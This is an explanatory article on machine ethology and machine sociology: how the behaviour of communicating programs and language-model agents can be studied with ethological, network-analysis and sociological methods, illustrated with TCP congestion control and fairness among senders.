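# Machine ethology and machine sociology: how communicating artificial agents form social structure

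## What do machine ethology and machine sociology study?

Machine ethology is the empirical study of how artificial agents behave, modelled on the study of animal behaviour. Machine sociology is the empirical study of the collective patterns that arise when these agents interact, such as who deals with whom, which habits spread, and whether groups form and last. Researchers in both fields observe and experiment on programs and robots. They do not need to assume that the agents have minds, and much of their evidence comes from very simple programs.

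Suppose two programs, A and B, run on the same network. Every ten seconds A sends B a short message, and B replies. If three seconds pass without a reply, A sends again. After three unanswered messages, A marks B as failed and switches to a third computer, C. Engineers use routines like this to detect when a machine has stopped working.

Someone who had never seen the code could learn from a log of the messages that A always starts, that B never sends anything unprompted, and that a message is repeated after three seconds of silence. They could discover the switch to C by unplugging B. They could not learn from the log why the limit is three seconds, or whether A has further rules that no event has yet triggered. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues noted in *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 review in Nature, that the public can often observe only the inputs and outputs of a commercial AI system. They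 added that even the source code may be a poor guide to what a system will do.

A and B are both *agents*, programs or devices that sense something of their surroundings and act on them, including on other agents. Someone wrote their *protocol*, the fixed set of rules for what messages they may send and how they respond to them. A *convention* is one of several workable ways of acting that agents keep to because other agents do, and nobody has to write it. If a hundred programs like A could each choose when to send their checks, and they drifted into sending them on the minute when the half-minute would have worked just as well, sending on the minute would be a convention.

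A *norm* is a rule of conduct that agents penalise one another for breaking. The hundred programs would have one if they began refusing requests from any program that sent too many checks. An *institution* is a rule or commitment that outlasts the occasion that produced it and shapes later dealings, such as a shared list of barred programs that next year's newcomers would also consult. An *emergent pattern* is a regularity of the whole population that nobody programmed any agent to produce. Both conventions and traffic jams can be emergent patterns.

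When a hundred programs all send messages on the minute, the log looks the same whether they gradually fell into that timing or a programmer set it. Much of the dispute over machine societies is about how to tell these two cases apart.

### Four questions about one program

Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology, separated four questions about any behaviour: what triggers and produces it (mechanism), how the individual acquired it (development), what consequences sustain it (function), and what history lies behind it (evolution). Rahwan and colleagues applied these questions to machines, and all four have answers even for a program as simple as A.

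The mechanism consists of a timer, a counter and the surroundings, since the same code would send many more repeats on a slow line. As for development, a programmer set the three-second limit, and an administrator may have changed it at installation. A learning program might have arrived at the limit from its own experience.

In an animal, the function of a behaviour is how it contributes to survival and reproduction. For a machine, Rahwan and colleagues look to the people and institutions that use it. A's behaviour persists because operators value early warning of failures and other developers copy what works. Evolution explains features carried over from earlier designs. If A's programmer borrowed the routine from an older program written for slower lines, the three-second limit remains on fast lines only because of that history.

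The analogy is weakest on this last point. Most animals inherit once, from two parents, whereas a single software update, designed for a purpose, can change the behaviour of millions of driverless cars at once. Selection among machines depends largely on human decisions, so explaining why a program is common requires studying companies as well as code.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) applied the ethologist's approach to a far more capable agent. They gave a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model, control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left it there for thirty hours without a task. The island reset every hour, but the agent's written notes carried over. They ran thirteen copies separately, all from the same starting state. From the recordings, the researchers drew up an ethogram, an inventory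 of a species' behaviours, and had a language model use it to label each run.

The copies came to behave differently. Eight climbed the taller of the island's two peaks. Another never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures in cubes. It was the only one whose notes didn't include combining a jump with a move. When the researchers later deleted notes about a technique, the agents did worse on the task that required it, which is direct evidence about development. The agents' restlessness is weaker evidence, because a file in each workspace described the agent as curious and easily bored. All of this work is machine ethology rather than machine sociology, since no agent ever met another.

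### From messages to social structure

In 1976, the British ethologist Robert Hinde proposed a three-level framework for moving from the study of one agent to the study of many. The first level is interactions, which are single events such as A's message and B's reply. The second is relationships, which *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* (Farine and Whitehead, 2015) summarizes as the content, quality and patterning of two individuals' interactions. The third is social structure, which is the nature, quality and patterning of the relationships among all the members of a group.

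Interactions become a relationship when earlier ones affect later ones. *Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* describes Hinde's relationships as arising when individuals generalise from their past dealings. As a working test for a population of machines, we can ask whether the same agents meet repeatedly and whether what happened between two of them changes how they deal with each other later. If so, we can ask whether those relationships form a pattern across the population that outlasts single encounters.

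A and B interact but barely have a relationship. They may exchange ten thousand messages, but the last exchange goes exactly like the first. The only trace of their past is a count of unanswered messages, which a single reply resets to zero.

A harder case is a network in which an administrator has assigned twenty programs to check on one another in fixed pairs. The pattern lasts, so it seems to count as social structure. The fact that somebody imposed it doesn't rule it out. *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans* points out that formal roles, such as those of employment, dictate many human relationships too. But the administrator's settings explain the whole pattern. To find anything more, an observer has to measure what remains after accounting for the design.

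Network analysis draws each agent as a node and each tie as a link. Here are five programs, with a link wherever two of them regularly exchange messages:

```
A ----- B
 \     /
  \   /
    C ----- D ----- E
```

An agent's *degree* is the number of links it has. Its *clustering coefficient* is the share of pairs of its contacts that are linked to each other. C's three contacts form three pairs (A and B, A and D, B and D), and only A and B are linked, so C's coefficient is one third.

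| Agent | Contacts | Degree | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 1 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 1 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 1/3 |
| D | C, E | 2 | 0 |
| E | D | 1 | undefined (no pairs) |

The triangle of A, B and C, which looks like a clique, is not evidence of a social process, because a triangle would often arise by chance. This can be checked against a *null model*, a comparison case without the supposed social process. The simplest null model places the five links at random. Of the 252 ways to do so, 180 produce at least one triangle. A stricter null model also keeps every agent's degree the same, which leaves six possible networks, three of them with a triangle.

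With real data, researchers usually shuffle the observations a thousand times or more and compare the observed network with the shuffled ones. Farine and Whitehead stress that the shuffling must match the explanation researchers want to rule out. For example, to test whether animals have preferred companions, researchers might swap only individuals seen in the same place at the same time, so that they don't mistake a shared feeding ground for a social preference. Kawam, Ostner and colleagues (2025), in *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure*, cite work that found fundamental flaws in the shuffling method, and they prefer to model explicitly how the interactions arose and how they were sampled.

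Kawam and colleagues also distinguish the relationship, which nobody can observe directly, from the full set of interactions and from the recorded sample of them. A network diagram can conflate the three. One grooming bout in one hour and a hundred bouts in a hundred hours give the same rate, but we can be much more confident in the second figure. In a closed experiment with machines, a complete log removes this sampling problem, but researchers must still decide how many messages, and of what kind, amount to an alliance.

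Researchers studying machines can also make comparisons that field biologists mostly cannot. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, point out that researchers can replay the interactions of language-model agents (agents whose decisions a large language model produces) under altered conditions. For example, they could keep the protocol and the connections between agents, erase each agent's memory of its partners, and run the population again. If a clique still forms, the agents' shared past did not cause it.

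### Social facts, and a stricter test

Hinde's ladder concerns who is tied to whom. In 1895 Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, described a different subject, the *social fact*. This is a collective regularity that exists outside the individual, constrains what individuals do, and can't be reduced to the behaviour of any one of them. Language is the standard example, because people don't invent their native language and can't be understood if they ignore it.

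Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, adapts this into the *artificial social fact*, a collective pattern that emerges from repeated interactions among artificial agents, cannot be reduced to any single agent's behaviour, and can then shape the behaviour of other agents. Bülbül notes that an agent may send the words "I trust you" without having anything resembling human trust, and the definition does not require it to.

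The second condition is easy to meet, since even the total traffic on a network is not any single agent's behaviour. The third excludes more cases, and researchers can test it by introducing a newcomer with a different habit and seeing whether that habit changes. Durkheim's test and Hinde's can also give different results. A population that mixes completely at random might still share a convention that binds every newcomer, while a set of exclusive, long-lasting pairs might have no rule in common.

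Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, ask for more than either. They say a valid society of AI agents must meet four conditions: its members have their own objectives, which can conflict; they share rules; they make the decisions themselves; and they form a large population whose sustained interactions produce patterns that can't be reduced to its individual members. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together fail the first condition because they serve one common goal. Trading programs that only execute a preset strategy fail the third, and Lee and colleagues would call them a society of the firms that run them. In their view, no existing population meets all four conditions.

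That is a reasonable standard for the word "society", but a poor first test for structure. A dozen baboons have relationships and ranks whether or not a dozen is enough to count as a society, and an observer can look for Hinde's levels in a log without first deciding which agents are autonomous. The point about trading firms still holds, though. When a pattern follows directly from the designers' choices, those choices explain it.

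### Four grades of agent

How far a population can climb Hinde's ladder depends partly on how much its members can remember about one another. The simplest agents, like A, follow a fixed rule. Agents at the next grade also remember their partners. A version of A that tallied which computers had answered, and went to the reliable ones first, would treat two partners differently because of their histories. An agent that learns can change the rule itself, perhaps by lengthening its three-second wait after too many false alarms.

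Agents of the highest grade model other agents. They can do this at different depths, called *orders of modelling*. At order zero, an agent predicts what another will do from past behaviour alone. At order one, it estimates what the other agent wants and believes, and at order two, it estimates what the other agent thinks of it. If A could model others, it might infer that B is silent because C has sent B too many requests, and so A might wait.

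Ferrarotti and colleagues give a general form for agents that learn by interacting. The internal state of agent *i* at the next step is

h<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = f<sub>i</sub>(e<sub>i</sub>(t+1), d<sub>i</sub>(t+1))

where *e* is what the agent observes of its environment, *d* is the information that reaches it from the latest exchange, and *f* is its way of learning from both. Since *d* depends in turn on the current states of all the agents, each is a source of influence and a receiver of it. One can read the four grades as differences in what *h* contains: a timer and a counter, then a record for each partner, then the rule itself, then an estimate of somebody else's *h*.

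Language-model agents do not fit neatly on this scale. As Ferrarotti and colleagues explain, their parameters stay fixed while they interact. They adapt to the text in their context, and may lose that adaptation when the text is removed. They also begin with extensive social knowledge learned from human writing, so a custom that appears among them may come from that knowledge rather than from their interaction.

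### The names

The names "machine ethology" and "machine sociology" are not settled. The nearest established term is "machine behaviour", which Rahwan and colleagues apply to single machines, collectives of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. Machine ethology roughly corresponds to the study of single machines, and machine sociology to the study of collectives. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* still uses "machine behavior" and likens the approach to ethology, while *AI Agent Behavioral Science (2025)* proposes its own title as the name for much the same programme. "Synthetic ethology" is an older and narrower term, which the computer scientist Bruce MacLennan used for building artificial populations to study how communication evolves.

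Ferrarotti and colleagues call for a "sociology of machines" and Bülbül for a "Sociology of Artificial Agents". Both would study how machines behave among themselves. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) covers populations that mix the two. The "sociology of AI" is a separate field that studies how AI affects work, inequality and other parts of human life. Ferrarotti and colleagues trace their proposal to the sociologist Steve Woolgar, who in 1985 criticised the habit of viewing machines as passive artefacts. They say much of the work that followed remained theoretical.

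## Why study machines with the methods of social science?

The case for a sociology of machines rests mostly on one argument:

1. Nobody can read the behaviour of a population of interacting agents off the behaviour of any one of them.
2. Researchers often cannot get at the agents' code, and when they can, it may tell them little about the population.
3. So anyone who wants to understand such a population has to observe it and experiment on it.

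Both premises are true of some machine populations but weak for others. The conclusion also doesn't justify using sociology in particular, since many sciences observe and experiment.

### One changed program in a hundred

Suppose a hundred programs share a server and can each move to a backup. The first program moves whatever the others do. The second moves once one other has moved, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, which waits for ninety-nine. All hundred end up on the backup. Now change the second program so that it waits for two others instead of one. The first program moves and nothing else happens. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of programs that move has fallen from a hundred to one. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter published models of this kind in 1978, for human crowds.)

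Testing one program alone would reveal its threshold but nothing about the outcome, so the first premise holds here. But someone with a list of all hundred thresholds could calculate the outcome. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, distinguish weak from strong emergence. A pattern is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the underlying system, and strongly emergent if explaining it takes new laws. A sociology of machines needs only weak emergence, because deriving the pattern is often too hard in practice.

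*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of *A new sociology of humans and machines*, reviews some less artificial cases. In simulations, pricing programs that learn by trial and error have arrived at anti-competitive prices without communicating. In experiments, groups of people and bots (automated players) that had to coordinate reached a solution sooner if the bots sat at well-connected points in the network and acted slightly at random, although the randomness would look like a fault in a test of one bot alone.

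### What the code leaves out

Herbert Simon, in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, gave an early example of the second premise. Time-sharing systems let many people use one computer at once. Their designers had only fragments of theory, and most of their predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate". They made progress mainly by building the systems and seeing how they behaved. They had access to the code but couldn't foresee how it would behave when many users made demands at the same time.

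Iyad Rahwan made a similar point fifty years later in a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*. A washing machine malfunctions mostly in ways its makers can predict. The behavior of even a simple program that only reposts messages is harder to predict once it interacts with people and other programs. Rahwan also imagined a future in which self-driving cars have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but one company's cars kill far fewer passengers and twice as many pedestrians. Those cars might pass every engineering benchmark, but an economist could find the problem in accident statistics without knowing how the cars work.

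The second premise is weaker for network protocols. Engineers publish the rules of most of them, and for some, mathematicians can prove how a large network will behave. In those cases, researchers can use observation to check the theory rather than to replace it.

Even if both premises hold, they aren't enough to justify using sociology. The pressure of a gas can't be determined from one molecule, for example, but physicists can explain it without social concepts. Social science becomes useful when agents treat one another differently because of past dealings, or follow a custom because others do. "Relationship" and "norm" then describe causes that a population average would miss. This argument gives researchers a reason to look for relationships and norms in a given population of machines, but they may not find any.

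### From Simon to socionics

Simon drew a general lesson from time-sharing. According to a University of Colorado course outline of the book, he thought the abstractness of computers had misled people into expecting computer science to be mathematical rather than empirical. But his example involves a computer and its users, not ties among programs.

Steve Woolgar put the question to sociologists in *Why not a Sociology of Machines* (1985). He surveyed discussions of AI and of expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, to find what their writers assumed about the difference between human behaviour and artificial intelligence. He found a marked rhetoric of progress and a narrow view of what sociology is competent to study. Other sociologists developed actor-network theory, which treats social order as the product of networks of people and things. In the 1990s Kathleen Carley,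 who later co-wrote the 2026 paper by Ferrarotti and colleagues, worked to connect AI with sociological theory.

German researchers around 2000 mainly wanted to carry ideas in the opposite direction, from sociology into engineering. They called their field socionics, by analogy with bionics, in which engineers borrow from biology. *Naming the Unnamable* (Malsch 2000) explains that human societies tolerate faults and adapt to change without central control, and that designers of large multi-agent systems wanted the same. Part of the need for these ideas came from a problem that the computer scientist Carl Hewitt had described in 1977. Two bodies of knowledge can each be consistent and still lead to contrary conclusions, and logic alone cannot settle which to accept, so programs that hold them have to negotiate.

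Malsch also hoped that multi-agent systems could help sociologists compare their theories of how individual action relates to social structure. The sociologist Harry Collins had denied that machines could model social life at all. Malsch answered that a program doesn't have to contain social life any more than a sociology book does. This is a good defence of using programs to model human society, but it leaves open whether programs have a society of their own. Malsch acknowledged that the paper offered reflections on a research programme rather than confirmed results.

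By 2024, Tsvetkova and colleagues could draw on evidence from markets, social media, Wikipedia and laboratory experiments. They distinguish three ways in which adding machines changes a population. First, machines act differently from people, so hidden bots alter the outcome even if everyone else behaves as before. Second, people treat machines differently from how they treat other people, and machines also interact with one another. Third, these interactions affect each other, as when people change their behaviour merely because they suspect that bots are present. To separate these effects, Tsvetkova and colleagues want experiments that compare human-only, mixed and machine-only networks.

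### Agents that arrive with social knowledge

Before language models, researchers who studied learning in groups of agents mostly used *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which agents start with almost no knowledge and adjust their parameters by trial and error to earn rewards. Language-model agents already have knowledge of promises, queues, grudges and votes when they first interact. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that this difference calls for a new approach.

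| | Agents trained from nothing | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Social knowledge at the start | Almost none | Extensive, from human text |
| How designers set goals | Numerical rewards | Written prompts |
| What changes during interaction | The agent's parameters | The text in its context |
| Typical difficulty | Every agent's partners keep changing as they learn | Running costs, long prompts, loss of coherence |
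| Usual measures of success | Total reward, speed and stability of learning | Task success, coherence, user satisfaction |

What an experiment can prove depends on whether its agents began with nothing or were built on language models. If agents that began with nothing start copying one another, their training must have produced the copying. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe several such results, including one in which an agent with no explicit model of other agents learned to exploit the effects of a teacher's actions. If language-model agents start forming queues, they may have learned to queue before the experiment. Ferrarotti and colleagues accept that interaction alone does not produce each agent's behaviour, and they look for novelty in the behaviour of the collective.

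One of the four pillars of their proposal, which they call an interactionist paradigm, is a theory borrowed from psychology, where researchers long argued over whether behaviour comes from a person's stable traits or from the situation. In a language-model agent, the traits come from training, and the situation consists of the prompt, the conversation so far and the other agents. An experimenter could test two models, each with the same two histories, and compare the four results. If a history of being cheated makes one model withhold help but doesn't change how the other behaves, the behaviour depends on the combination of model and history.

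Social science methods also help with causal inference. In a drug trial, researchers can usually assume that one patient's pill has no effect on another patient. That assumption fails when agents interact, because changing one agent's prompt also changes the messages its partners receive, so those partners are no longer an unaffected comparison group. One remedy is to run many separate populations and change the prompt in half of them, which is much easier with programs than with people.

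Information theory, the third pillar, would supply common measures. The *mutual information* between two agents' choices X and Y is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

or how much, in bits, one choice reveals about the other. Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest using it to look for shared norms. Take two programs that can each send their checks on the minute or the half-minute, and suppose researchers replay the whole population many times. If the two always agree, but on the minute in half the replays and on the half-minute in the rest, their mutual information is one bit. If they choose the minute in every replay, it is zero, even though they agree perfectly.

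The measure can therefore separate, across replays, a convention that might have gone either way from a default that came with the programs, but it cannot show that the programs influenced each other. An administrator who tossed a coin before each replay and set both clocks to match would also produce one bit. To trace influence, Ferrarotti and colleagues propose *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one agent's past improves a prediction of another's next move, beyond what the second agent's own past offers. Transfer entropy can also mislead, for example when a third agent prompts both, one slightly later than the other.

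The remaining pillar is the sociology of machines. Researchers would start by testing human theories of roles, norms and deviance on machines, and would expect some of the theories to fail. The paper is a perspective and reports no experiments, so it offers these tools for others to try.

### When does a population count as a society?

Ferrarotti and colleagues would study any collective of such agents. Lee and colleagues reserve the word "society" for populations that meet four conditions: individual objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale and complexity.

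Some of the requirements are looser than they sound. Individual objectives needn't differ, so a market of agents that all maximise their own profit qualifies as a society, because each could pursue its profit at the others' expense. An autonomous agent may take its goal from a user, as long as it decides how to act. Other requirements exclude agents that act for their users on the open internet with no shared rules or way to settle disputes, however often they meet. They also exclude the commercial chatbots that serve billions of people, because these chatbots form no lasting relationships with one another.

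To back their verdict that no system yet has all four, Lee and colleagues go through the existing ones:

| System | What it has | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Small simulated communities | Autonomous interaction | Individual objectives, scale |
| A simulation with 10,000 agents | Scale and complexity | Individual objectives; the designers fixed the rules |
| Experiments on conventions | Decentralised decisions | Individual objectives, complexity |
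| Simulated markets | Conflicting objectives | Scale; only limited autonomy |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Scale and complexity | Evidence of autonomy and of stable individual objectives |

The last row shows a problem with applying the standard. An outside observer can't tell from public posts whether an agent acted on its own decision or on its user's instructions, and so may be unable to tell whether a population qualifies. Another problem is that the requirement for rules, read strictly, would exclude a population whose rules were only beginning to form, even though that is one of the more interesting cases a sociologist of machines could hope to study.

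Lee and colleagues also want to turn the properties into adjustable settings, such as how many kinds of action an agent may take or how often the platform audits it. This seems a better use of the list, because researchers could vary one setting at a time and record which collective patterns depend on it, without having to decide when a group of agents counts as a society.

### Whose society is it?

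Lee and colleagues object that the real society behind trading programs is that of the firms, and this objection applies more widely. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that when Wikipedia bots keep undoing each other's edits, the cause is rarely direct disagreement between the bots. The edits are routine maintenance or reflect conflicts between the bots' human owners. A sociologist who treated the bots as rivals would therefore mistake maintenance for conflict or overlook the dispute between the owners.

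But what operators build can produce a pattern that none of them wanted or expected. In the pricing simulations, the programs had a goal of profit and no instruction to keep prices up, so knowing what the owners intended would not have been enough to predict the result. Researchers can also test whether current relations between the owners sustain a pattern by running the same programs in a closed copy of the system, without the owners. If the pattern returns, those relations do not sustain it, although it may still result from the owners' earlier choices. The objection therefore applies to only some claims about machine societies.

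The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects on moral grounds, arguing that giving machines agency takes responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. Rahwan replied in the Quanta Magazine interview that "behaviour" does not imply free will, since we can study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms. That clarifies the term, but a company could still use it to avoid responsibility, whatever scientists mean by it. Ferrarotti and colleagues give a better answer, which is that when harm arises from a collective, it is hard to hold anyone responsible until somebody has traced its causes through the interactions.

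### Are language models agents at all?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, object to seeing language models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model compresses a vast body of human writing, much as a market price compresses economic detail into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

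Most of this is compatible with machine sociology. In this field, an agent only has to sense and act. Social scientists have always studied social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and colleagues want them to study language models too, and suggest building "society-like" ecologies in which different models debate one another. One of the four, the sociologist James Evans, also co-wrote the paper by Ferrarotti and colleagues.

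Anthropomorphism is a stronger objection to particular descriptions of machine behaviour. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) separate what can be observed of a machine's behaviour from the intentions and understanding that people read into it. They warn that a pattern familiar from human life may arise from a different process in machines. For example, an observer can establish that agents have stopped answering a member that broke a rule, but would need a different kind of evidence to call this resentment.

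Language-model agents may also still be repeating customs learned from human writing. Researchers can reduce this concern by setting problems that human writing does not readily answer, such as agreeing on a name for a meaningless shape.

### Multi-agent in name only

Computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems since the 1980s. La Malfa and colleagues, writing from that field, argue that many systems of language-model agents are called multi-agent systems but lack the properties of one. Developers mostly train each model on its own to answer users, then write its role into a prompt. A central program, the orchestrator, often decides which agent does what. The agents' environment usually consists of text.

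Timing is also a problem. In most of these systems the agents work in sequence or in parallel batches. In a properly asynchronous system, each agent acts when it is ready and may receive new data before it has finished with the old. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that modelled or discussed asynchronous agents, and for comparison they cite a list of more than 1,400 articles on multi-agent language-model systems. This matters for studying social structure because if an orchestrator relays every message, the network has a hub by design, and a fixed speaking order may decide which agent appears to lead.

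Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that their questions are complementary. Researchers can ask how influence spreads and what collective patterns appear, whatever the design. This is a good defence of studying these systems, because even a heavily scripted population can surprise its designers. Some of the engineering has also advanced. Wooldridge, who co-wrote the original complaint, reports in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that common standards for language-model agents are rapidly gaining traction.

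The reply does not answer the complaint about measurement. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few define clear metrics for it. Most describe notable episodes instead. They acknowledge that researchers in other sciences also recognise emergence by observation, as with flocking birds. But researchers who prompt their agents have given them instructions, which biologists do not do with birds, so they need a measure and a comparison case before they can attribute the behaviour to interaction between the agents.

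### Many copies of one model

Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that even identically trained agents can produce different collective outcomes, depending on their starting conditions, which agents meet and the context. They cite the range of conventions and degrees of polarisation in recent experiments. Their argument answers the concern that a population of models might amount to copies of one agent, because developers train models on overlapping data and tune them to similar preferences, which tends to make different models behave alike.

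Uniform agents can still show collective behavior worth studying. If all hundred programs on the shared server wait for another to move first, none ever moves. If none of them waits, they all switch to the backup at once, which may be worse. Tsvetkova and colleagues make a related point about high-frequency trading algorithms, which can set off cascades by reacting in similar ways to the same public information.

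Differences in behavior among agents are not enough to show that they influenced one another. Cloos and colleagues left thirteen copies of a coding assistant on separate islands, and the copies came to behave differently without ever meeting. To show that interaction caused a difference, researchers have to compare copies that spent the same time alone to agents that interacted, and to show that it caused agreement, they have to find out what each copy would have chosen before it met any others.

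## How do network protocols produce collective behaviour?

Network protocols are a good place to start because researchers can compare any pattern in the traffic with the published rule that each agent follows, which often fits into a few lines of code. The agents in this section store almost no information about one another, yet they can still share a link fairly. They also produce jams and endless disputes that no engineer intended.

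### Sharing a link

Computers send data over the internet in packets, which routers pass from link to link. When packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue, and when the queue is full it drops any more that arrive. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets it gets. If an acknowledgement takes too long, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again.

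In October 1986, Internet traffic between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to how sending programs handled delay. As queues grew, acknowledgements came back late, and senders repeated packets that were still on their way. The copies made the queues longer, which delayed more acknowledgements. Each program followed a sensible rule, to resend whatever seemed lost, but together they filled most of the link with duplicates.

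To relieve congestion, the computers sending data had to slow down, but nobody could tell each one by how much. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* explains that the internet's designers wanted it to work over many types of network without a central manager of resources. They could not assume that a network would accept or refuse traffic in advance, so the computers at the ends had to control congestion themselves.

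In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) studied how senders can share a link when each receives only a single bit, which shows whether the link is overloaded. Senders have no information about the link's capacity, the number of other senders, or how fast the others are sending. Chiu and Jain recommended a rule called *additive increase, multiplicative decrease*, under which every sender adds the same constant to its rate while the link has room and multiplies its rate by the same fraction when the link is overloaded.

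Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100. Sender A starts at a rate of 80 and sender B at 10. Each raises its rate by 1 at every step, and both halve their rates whenever the total passes 100.

| Moment | A | B | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10 | 70 | 0.62 |
| First overload | 86 | 16 | 70 | 0.68 |
| After halving | 43 | 8 | 35 | 0.68 |
| Second overload | 68 | 33 | 35 | 0.89 |
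| After halving | 34 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 0.89 |
| Third overload | 59 | 41.5 | 17.5 | 0.97 |
| After halving | 29.5 | 20.75 | 8.75 | 0.97 |
| Fourth overload | 54.5 | 45.75 | 8.75 | 0.99 |

When both senders increase their rates by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and when both halve their rates, the gap halves too. A began with eight times B's rate, but by the fourth overload its rate is only a fifth higher than B's. Both rates keep climbing to about 50 and dropping back to about 25.

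The last column is the index that Chiu and Jain used to measure fairness among *n* senders with rates *x*:

F = (Σx)² / (n Σx²)

The fairness index equals 1 when all n senders have equal rates and 1/n when one sender has all the bandwidth. It depends only on the ratios between rates, so it rises when both senders increase their rates by the same amount and stays the same when both halve them. Halving lowers the rates so that the next round of equal increases can change their ratio again.

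Other simple rules fail to equalise the rates. If both senders subtract the same constant when the link is overloaded, the gap between them stays at 70. If they multiply both to increase and to decrease their rates, A always has eight times as much as B. If they multiply to increase and subtract to decrease, inequality grows. For example, raising rates of 80 and 10 by a fifth gives 96 and 12, and subtracting 10 from each leaves 86 and 2.

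Chiu and Jain also proved that, among rules of the form "new rate = *a* + *b* × old rate", the decrease has to be purely multiplicative. A negative *a* would make the rates less equal. A positive *a* would make them more equal, but a sender with a very low rate would speed up while the link was overloaded. Each sender must lower its own rate because it cannot know whether the others will slow down enough to compensate, so *a* must be 0. For the increase, adding a constant amount brings the rates to equal shares fastest.

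Chiu and Jain's proof assumes one bottleneck and that all senders receive the same signal and react at the same moment. They noted that convergence is no longer guaranteed if some senders get feedback much later than others, and left that case for further study.

Jacobson and Karels adopted the rule after hearing Jain present it. Chiu and Jain's scheme needed routers to set a bit in each packet, which would have meant changing every router. Jacobson and Karels used lost packets as the signal instead, because networks already dropped packets when overloaded. Each sender has a *window*, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. The sender halves its window when an acknowledgement fails to arrive in time, and otherwise adds about one packet per round trip. Jacobson and Karels admitted that their reasons for halving were partly "handwaving" and that one packet was almost certainly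 too large an increase.

A test of the change used four pairs of machines that shared a link able to carry about 25 kilobytes per second. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats. One connection got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5, one got 0.5, and the remaining capacity of 6 or so was wasted. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and no capacity was wasted. Two connections got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5, which raised the fairness index from about 0.75 to 0.93. The remaining inequality arose because two of the receiving machines ran older software that saved up acknowledgements, so their senders transmitted in bursts and lost more packets.

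### When one sender refuses to back off

Suppose A and B have both reached 50, and A's owner installs a version that never halves. At the next overload, B drops to about 25 and A stays at 51. Both then climb until the link is full, and again only B drops. By the fifth overload, A has 85 and B has less than 16. If B's owner then installs the same version, nothing reduces the load, and the link heads toward conditions like those of 1986.

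Senders sharing a link are all better off if everyone limits their sending rate than if no one does, but any one sender does better by breaking the rule. Penalties would enforce a social norm, but the senders cannot penalise each other. If sender A breaks the rule, sender B cannot tell, because it would lose packets in the same way if several rule-following senders had just joined. B responds by halving its own rate, which leaves more capacity for A.

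Jacobson and Karels wrote that senders can keep a network within its capacity but cannot ensure that they share it fairly, because only the routers where flows meet have enough information. They planned to have routers detect congestion early and signal it by dropping packets. A machine that took more than its fair share would then lose most of its packets. This penalty would come from the router rather than from other senders.

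The congestion control rule spread because it came with the software, after Jacobson and Karels built it into Berkeley Unix. It is like a weakly enforced norm in that it benefits everyone, but a sender can gain by breaking it and the other senders can do little about a violation. The rule survives mainly because few people change the default, and most computer users have never chosen a congestion rule.

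However, companies that write their own networking software can change how it behaves. In 2016 Google introduced an algorithm called BBR, which sets a sender's rate from estimates of the path's capacity and shortest round-trip time, so the sender does not halve its rate when a single packet is lost. In 2019 Ranysha Ware and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested one BBR connection on a link shared with connections that back off after losses. The BBR connection took about 40% of the capacity, even against sixteen competitors, when an equal share would have been 6%. They traced this to BBR's limit on how much data it keeps in transit, which its designers had set high to allow for late acknowledgements. Later versions of BBR also respond to losses.

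A sender can take an unfair share without anyone intending to cheat. Chiu and Jain's proof of fairness applies when every sender follows the same rule, and a new rule can change everyone's share even if it was harmless when tested on its own.

### Messages that fall into step

Routers also send each other updates about which destinations they can reach. Under several older protocols, each router sent an update at a fixed interval, such as every 30, 90 or 120 seconds. Engineers expected the updates to stay spread out because the routers started at different times. In 1988, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory restarted a group of routers after a failure and found that within hours they were all sending their updates at the same time.

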